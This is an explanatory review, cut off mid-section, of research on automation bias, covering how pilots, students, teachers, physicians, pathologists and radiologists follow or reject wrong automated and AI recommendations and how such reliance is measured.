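# Whether people act on unexpected AI recommendations: evidence from automation bias research

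## What counts as an unexpected recommendation, and how following it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, and to discount or fail to look for evidence against it. Psychologists began studying it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and have since found it in medicine and other work with computer aids. People also make the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's advice when it would have served them better than their own judgement. Both errors are easiest to see when a recommendation is unexpected, because advice that matches what a person already meant to do doesn't change their behaviour.

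Adam Hart, a nurse in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, faced this kind of decision. He was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Euronews (2025), the protocol for such a flag was to give a large dose of intravenous fluids immediately. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

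The alert could have been right about the infection even if the fluids were wrong for this patient. Hart had to defy a colleague as well as disregard the alert, because a protocol had turned the alert into an order. Most experiments leave out that social pressure and test one person at one screen.

### The terms

The term "automation bias" came out of research at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper on computers that recommend decisions to pilots and air traffic controllers. Two years later, in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). That definition assumes the errors happen because people rely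 on the cue instead of looking for information. The same researchers went on to test whether people fail to look, or look and then discount what they see. Since that is an empirical question, it is safer to define the bias by what people do.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two errors that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because an automated aid recommended it, either without checking other information or despite it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not flag the problem. Hart would have made a commission error if he had started the fluids because of the alert. If the system had not flagged a septic patient, and the staff had missed the signs because they were waiting for an alert, they would have made an omission error. Omission errors involve no recommendation, so the evidence on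 unexpected advice is mostly about commission errors.

Complacency, a related idea, means paying less attention to an automated system that one assumes is working. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Complacency can contribute to either kind of error, because someone who has stopped reading the gauges will not notice that they contradict the aid.

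In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that algorithms had outperformed human judges, but the experts concerned were sceptical. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. They used the term for choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that predicts better, and their experiments tested one cause, seeing the model make mistakes.

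Later writers have often treated the finding as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, objected that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human. The term "algorithm aversion" is most useful when it means only the rejection of an algorithm's advice that is at least as good as the alternative, typically after seeing the algorithm err. Hart's refusal does not fit this definition, because the evidence he had favored the alternative.

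Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and stress that this requires telling right advice from wrong. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will perform well, but is only complying with it.

### How a recommendation can diverge

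A recommendation is unexpected if it conflicts with what the person sees, what they believe, their orders, or their understanding of what the system is for. These kinds of conflict differ in what the person can use to judge the recommendation.

Hart's alert contradicted visible evidence, so looking at the patient was enough to expose the problem. In other cases, a recommendation is far from the person's own estimate, and no visible evidence shows which is more accurate. For example, a pathologist might estimate that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, while the software estimates 70%. The gap suggests that at least one estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

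Advice can also be suspect because of its source, even when it is plausible in itself. If a monitor raised a false alarm ten minutes ago, staff may doubt its next alarm because they remember the last one. Staff in some hospitals face this every day. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that, by Mitchell's estimate, about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert.

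Other recommendations are unexpected because of what they ask for. If a sepsis tool asked for a nurse's password, or told the nurse to send a patient's records to an outside address, the request would be entirely outside the tool's purpose but might contain no factual error to check. Finally, some recommendations would harm a third party or the person who follows them. These can be based on an accurate prediction and still be wrong to carry out, so the person has to judge whether the action is permissible as well as whether the prediction is true.

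These situations draw on different abilities: reading a gauge, weighing one guess against another, remembering a failure, noticing that a request is out of place, and refusing to hurt somebody. Results from one may not carry over to another. Neither a high following rate for false engine warnings nor the abandonment of a forecasting model after one visible error is strong evidence of whether people would obey a harmful instruction. Real cases also mix these situations. The sepsis alert, for example, both contradicted the evidence and endangered the patient.

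### Following rates and what accuracy hides

The simplest measure is the following rate, the share of recommendations that people act on. It means little unless researchers calculate it separately for correct and incorrect advice.

Suppose an aid makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. User A follows all of them. User B follows 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Since each question has only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

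| | Right recommendations followed (of 90) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 10) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| User B | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 |

User B acts on half as many wrong recommendations as the other user but scores only half a point higher, because rejecting 4.5 right recommendations cancels most of the gain. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the two users do almost equally well, but User B is much safer if acting on a wrong recommendation does far more damage than rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often people act on wrong advice, which is what matters here.

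A pooled following rate also hides which recommendations people reject. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 recommendations, someone who follows exactly 90 could score 100 by rejecting the ten wrong ones, or 80 by rejecting ten right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes how, in general, the range of possible scores narrows as people follow more recommendations, until at full reliance the score equals the AI's own accuracy.

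In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with help from an AI assistant on items where the model's confidence was low. Some forms of help appeared to be the most useful when the AI's verdict was correct and the most harmful when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was no higher than without help. Showing raters only the evidence and search results worked better, raising accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the items the AI had right without reducing it on the others.

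Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. These participants followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although by design it was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. They became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

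### Switching

A person can follow a recommendation without being influenced by it. If Hart had already intended to give fluids, giving them would not have shown that the alert influenced him. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states formally that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice.

Many experimenters use a two-step procedure in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. In a yes-or-no task, there are four possible outcomes when the advice disagrees with the first answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is under-reliance. In the other two outcomes, the participant keeps a right answer despite wrong advice or switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

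Researchers compute the share of answers switched in more than one way. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts switches to the AI's answer as a fraction of disagreements, whereas Raees and Papangelis describe the measure as a percentage of decisions. Someone who disagrees with an aid on 20 of 100 cases and switches to its answer on 10 of those has a switch rate of 50% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

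In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages alone and then, two weeks later, with AI help. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which counts only estimates that were right at first and that bad advice then overturned. The rate leaves out cases in which an expert was already wrong and bad advice confirmed the mistake, so it isn't directly comparable to a plain rate of following wrong advice.

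Results differ between settings even when the measures are identical. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts did an art task and professionals did a dermatology task. On items where the AI gave misleading advice, accuracy fell from a baseline of about 51% in both groups to 34% in art and 44% in dermatology. The dermatology group kept correct first answers more often (85% against 67%) but accepted useful corrections less often (10% against 31%), so some of its resistance to bad advice may have been resistance to advice in general. Because both the tasks and the people differed, it is impossible to say how much expertise contributed.

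The two-step procedure has people commit to an answer before they see the advice, but a nurse or a pilot often sees the advice before forming any opinion. People who have already committed to an answer may cling to it more than people who haven't. Raees and Papangelis found the procedure in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed, and 20 of the 22 tested novices.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

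weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance between a person's first guess and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when participants believed the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. For a participant whose first guess was 143 pounds, 20 pounds below the advice, those averages correspond to moving up 9 pounds to 152 and 6 pounds to 149.

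Whether people give advice too much weight depends on how good the advice is, so the higher figure alone doesn't show automation bias. For advice from one randomly chosen person, the usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, which averages the two opinions, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. The 163 pounds was the mean of 415 people's estimates, and the correct answer was 164, so anyone who adopted the advice outright would have been within a pound. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than advice from people, but less than its accuracy justified.

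The ratio can also be undefined or hard to interpret, as Rosbach and colleagues explain. It is negative when a person moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when a person overshoots it. When the first estimate equals the advice, the ratio is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Many researchers cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people reacted. When the first estimate is close to the advice, small changes produce extreme values. For example, a participant who goes from 160 to 166 after hearing 163 has a weight of advice of 2.

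These calculations can't be used for a request for a password, because there is no first estimate to compare with and often no correct answer. A researcher can only count how many people comply and, ideally, compare the result with that of a group that received the same request from a different source.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Many studies also ask people how much they trust a system. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, or may have to use a system they distrust.

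In a simulated flight task, Skitka found a clear gap between how accurate students thought an automated aid was and how often they followed it. The aid's directives were right 94% of the time, but students estimated about 82% on average, which would have classed them as mild sceptics on a questionnaire. Yet they carried out an average of 3.92 of the 6 directives that their other instruments contradicted, even though they knew those instruments were always accurate.

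People may also endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice. They are attached to their own intuitions, and Logg and colleagues point to evidence that they will follow an intuition even while admitting that another judgement is more likely to be correct. Logg and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how far participants changed their own estimates, in most cases with payment depending on the final answer.

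## Advice that contradicts the evidence on the screen

Pilots and students in simulators have often acted on wrong advice even when another instrument on the same screen showed the correct answer. Checking that instrument took only a glance or a few mouse clicks, so this should be the easiest kind of wrong recommendation to catch.

### The false engine fire

In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, flew simulated flights. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation sometimes missed a problem and sometimes reported one that did not exist. One false report was an engine fire message on the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew. While preparing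 for the flights, the pilots were reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the false fire message, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, all of them did. Yet on a questionnaire after the flights, the pilots answered that they would need other signs besides such a message to establish that there was a fire.

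Pilots also remembered several other indicators that had confirmed the fire and cited them to justify the shutdown, but none of those indicators had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it also occurred in a later study of air crews. In Mosier's view, experience can work against pilots here, because they tend to see what they expect to see.

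The pilots gave these accounts after they had shut the engine down, so the false memories do not establish what they believed at the time. They may have thought then that the other signs were there, or filled them in later to make sense of what they had done. Either way, a pilot who sincerely tells an investigator "I checked" may be wrong.

Pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. In a 1996 paper on parallel studies of students and commercial pilots, Mosier and colleagues reported the same pattern in both groups. However, trying to make the pilots in the 1998 study accountable had no significant effect. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so experiments that manipulate accountability are needed to tell whether feeling accountable itself helps.

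### The same task with and without an aid

The pilot study doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the automation, because people also miss things on instrument panels without a computer aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this with a simpler flight task, which Skitka describes in the final report to NASA.

Eighty students each used a screen divided into four parts. In one part, they used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. In another, they watched a map and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker. A third part held gauges that occasionally drifted into a red zone and required another button press. For half of the students, the fourth part displayed messages from an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses; the other half had no aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events over eight trials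 and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so the aid had made people less watchful. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%.) The measure was lenient, because the researchers counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing something.

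The students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six, so they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student avoided all six errors, and 23% made all six.

The aid still improved the total score. Subtracting Skitka's average for the 88 events that the aid handled correctly from the average for all 100 gives the score on the 12 that it got wrong:

| | Aid right (88 events) | Aid wrong or silent (12 events) | All 100 events |
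|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 83.0 | 5.6 | 88.7 |
| Students without it | 71.9 | 11.8 | 83.7 |

Users gained about 11 correct responses from having the aid and lost about 6. An employer who looked only at the last column would correctly conclude that the aid was working well on average.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. This is evidence that people left this work to the aid as they would to a colleague. But they filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have based their answers on what they had noticed themselves doing.

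### A second pair of eyes

Skitka's group tested whether a second crew member, like the second pilot on an airliner, catches what the first misses. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the instruments. The task had the same six opportunities for each type of error.

Across all conditions, participants made an average of 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors. Pairs did no better than individuals, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

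The researchers also varied the training. Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments made an average of 3.84 commission errors. Those told that they must check every instruction made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Another group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, made 2.59. Even these students followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce omission errors. Skitka relates the results to a general human tendency to minimize cognitive effort.

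The second student in each pair may have had less attention to spare for checking the aid, because the researchers assigned that student 75 multiplication problems during the flight to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A person whose only job was to check the aid might have caught more of its mistakes. Professional crews made the same kinds of errors in a parallel NASA study, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

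### How common the error is

Goddard and colleagues pooled results from health care in a 2012 review and estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no such advice. This figure is mainly of historical interest because it averages over different tasks and older systems, and the rate at which people accept wrong advice can vary widely even within one task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites two earlier experiments from the same research programme that used a simulated life-support system. In one, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and in the other 75% did.

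### Three ways the evidence can lose

People may make a commission error despite contrary evidence on the screen because they don't look at the evidence, look at it without taking it in, or notice the conflict but trust the aid more. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display might help someone who never finds the right gauge, but it would do little for someone who reads the gauge correctly and disbelieves it.

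Skitka tested whether people disbelieve gauges that contradict a computer or simply fail to check them, by giving people the gauge readings directly. Seventy students read a scenario in which they were flying a two-engine aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then chose between the two engines 18 times, and were told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. If people discount gauges because a computer disagrees with them, the students should still have preferred the computer.

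On average, the students favored neither the computer nor the gauges, scoring 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most chose whichever source was more reliable. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges rather than discounted them.

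That inference is weaker than it looks. The students in the scenarios had no joystick to attend to and no time limit. They were also given each source's reliability as a percentage, so they could choose by comparing two numbers, which operators can rarely do. A written scenario also states what the gauges indicate, so the students could not fail to check the gauges or look at them without taking in the readings. The results therefore cannot distinguish between these two failures.

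Manzey and colleagues could separate them because they recorded which readings each participant opened. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. When something went wrong, an alarm came on and, for most participants, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The readings needed to check it were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell from the log whether a check was complete.

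In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In a group of 14 who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the problem was well within the students' ability.

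Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and the other 7 had skipped a necessary reading. The students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

This points to looking without taking in, but someone who noticed the conflict and quickly dismissed it might show the same timing. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students, half of whom had already seen the aid fail once. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it:

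| What the 11 students had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Skipped at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported the conflict and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Among the 77 who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked. Three of the four students in the middle row of the table said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower. This resembles the pilots' phantom memories, but here the log recorded that the students had the true value on the screen moments earlier. They may still have registered the number and forgotten it once they had settled on an answer. Eleven people are also too few to estimate the proportions precisely. But across both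 experiments, incomplete checking explains less than half of the errors, which is hard to reconcile with Skitka's view that people simply fail to check.

Studies of pilots also suggest that looking at the right information is not enough to prevent errors. Manzey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots in a simulator looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. They also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots using an automated aid to deal with ice on the wings or tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots followed it even though contradictory evidence reached them through their sense of movement, without their having to look for it. Wrong information was more harmful when the aid also recommended what to do than when it only identified where the ice was.

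Pilots do not always overlook a conflict, however. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who met contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, checked more sources and double-checked more often. When they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. According to Mosier, modern cockpits make a thorough search harder because designers have simplified the displays by hiding the underlying data. A pilot may have to know that a reading exists to find it.

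### Attention and habit

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute most of these errors to failures of attention. In their model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation together lead people to withdraw attention from the task the machine is doing, which produces complacency and most automation bias. Someone who has withdrawn attention may stop opening the gauges, or may keep opening them out of habit without thinking about what they show. The model fits less well when someone deliberately sides with the machine, since that person has paid attention and made a poor judgement.

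Each time the aid is right, people trust it more and see less reason to check it. If they then check less and nothing bad happens, they are likely to check even less carefully next time. A visible failure tends to lower their trust and make them check more carefully.

The evidence for this gradual slide is mixed. In the first life-support experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but the ones they dropped were useful but not necessary. They still opened about 93% of the necessary ones, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. In the second experiment, among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis that came after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 accepted one that came after twenty. Under the model, more students should have accepted the later one, although the difference was too small to show that acceptance fell.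 A few hours in a laboratory may also be too short to produce habits that operators form over months or years.

The effort a check required mattered somewhat more. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis fell furthest short on these hardest checks. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the interventions.

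### Whether following the alarm is reasonable

A pilot could defend shutting down the engine. Fire warnings are usually right, an engine fire can kill everyone on board, and most aircraft can fly with one engine off. On this view, the pilots were sensibly cautious, and researchers who knew there was no fire were wrong to call it a bias. In a related defence, Aviation Today says that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before suspecting a hardware or programming fault.

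Skitka's car and nuclear scenarios give this argument some support. In the nuclear scenario, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor. For half of them, the computer warned of overheating while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the other half the reverse was true. The students tended to believe whichever source gave the warning, with average scores of 0.36 towards the computer when it gave the warning and 0.38 towards the gauges when they did. They favoured shutting down much more strongly when an overheating reactor might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students were more willing to pull over after a warning in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky.

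People in these scenarios favoured acting on a warning over doing nothing, and it made little difference whether the warning came from a computer. In the engine-fire study, only the computer gave a warning, and the other indicators merely failed to confirm it. Some of what looks like deference to automation in that study may therefore be a general readiness to act on warnings. If so, people might have been more likely to resist a computer that wrongly advised them to leave an engine running.

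Caution does not explain the student flight task. No one was in danger, and the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Their best defense is that checking every instruction would have taken attention away from the joystick, and that an aid that is right 94% of the time may not be worth checking. But whether it is worth checking also depends on the effort involved, which here was a glance at another part of the same screen.

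The pilots' answers also count against the defence. By their own standard, the message alone was not enough, and a pilot who had knowingly chosen to play safe would have had no need to remember confirming signs that were never there. The life-support students did not appear to be weighing a reliable aid against a conflicting gauge either, since only one of the 11 who went wrong in the second experiment could describe the conflict. Four others had opened every reading they needed, so they had already done the work that relying on the aid was supposed to save.

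## Whether expertise protects against wrong AI advice

Most of the people who followed wrong instructions in the flight and life-support simulators were students who had only recently learned the task. But the airline pilots also shut down a healthy engine, even though professionals' years of training should make a bad recommendation easier to notice. Experiments published in 2026 tested teachers, physicians, pathologists and army cadets. Expertise helped in some of them, but mostly when people also had something besides the advice to judge by.

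### A mark that was too low

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

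The teachers only had to count the correct answers to find the fair mark. Yet when the suggested mark was too harsh, their own marks missed the fair one by an average of 1.38 points if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average gap under the colleague label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, which is not a significant difference.

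A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by 3 points. On average, the teachers corrected only about half of that error under either label, with roughly a further tenth of those 3 points left uncorrected under the AI label. The suggested mark may have influenced them more than its source did. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment did not measure what they would have given without one.

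The headline of Monash University's press statement about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than the result. The label had a detectable effect only on harsh marks, and the teachers were on the whole slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. The estimate for lenient marks was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of both conditions together found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

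Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability could account for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. However, teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify staying close to its mark. Teachers who saw the AI label also rated the grader's ability lower, on average, than those who saw the colleague label, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

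The effect of the label did not vary with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. In the university's statement, Megalokonomou worries that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors.

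### Learning from patients

Doctors may have to see how patients do before they can tell whether advice is any good. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians online and gave each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether that patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

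In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
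| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

These effects are large. Cohen's d (here, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was 0.91 and 0.95 for the decision to treat, and about 0.7 for the ratings in both experiments.

With the working drug, the physicians' choices helped hide the fact that the labels were wrong. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who looked only at recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. Comparing only the treated patients would have revealed the error, because they recovered equally often in both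 groups.

That cannot explain the results for the useless drug, since patients recovered equally often whether or not the physicians treated them. On average, the physicians treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. They could therefore fairly compare recovery with and without the drug, but they still rated it at 47.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been a sensible response to an unknown disease, because doctors learn to work within established classifications. This is a better defence of the treatment decisions than of the ratings, for which the physicians had to judge what the drug had actually done. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a human expert, so they don't show that it mattered that the labels came from an AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the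 public, without explicitly presenting the labels as AI-generated. Medical training did not prevent the error, but the physicians had little chance to use what they knew because the disease was invented.

### Years of experience

The 28 pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study could use their expertise, because they judged real tissue images, and more than half of them had over 15 years of experience. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate of the tumour cell percentage as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 560 readings with AI help, the experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38.

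Those 38 cases make up the 7% automation bias rate. That rate is a share of all readings, including the many in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. But no comparison group repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may have occurred only because people's estimates vary when they judge the same thing twice. A ten-second time limit did not make the reversals more frequent, but it increased the average size of the resulting errors from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

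More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The experts' average weight of advice was 0.51, on a version of the measure bounded between 0 and 1. Each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15) was associated with a drop of about 0.06, or about 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. However, only two experts had under five years of experience.

Radiologists show a similar pattern. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and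 without AI, including scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

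Very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, while wrong suggestions had no effect on very experienced readers of the brain scans. The brain scan results rest on 30 readings per cell, so they are weak evidence that experience can remove the effect completely. The mammography figures probably exaggerate how much a wrong suggestion harms accuracy, because the comparison mammograms came with correct suggestions, which may have improved accuracy.

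Experts who follow less AI advice do not necessarily judge it better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. When the two conflicted, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 26 times, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of those cases. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so resisting the AI more often would have led to more wrong diagnoses overall.

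*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Giving them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is a mistake if both come from the same image. A misleading shadow, for example, could lead the radiologist and the AI to make the same error, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

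### Cadets and the public

These medical experiments compared professionals with one another, so they cannot show whether professionals resist wrong advice better than other people. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a national security study, comes closer to that comparison. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident.

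In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone learned to tell the aircraft apart by three features of the wings and tail, and practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback. In the main task, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. They then saw the advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

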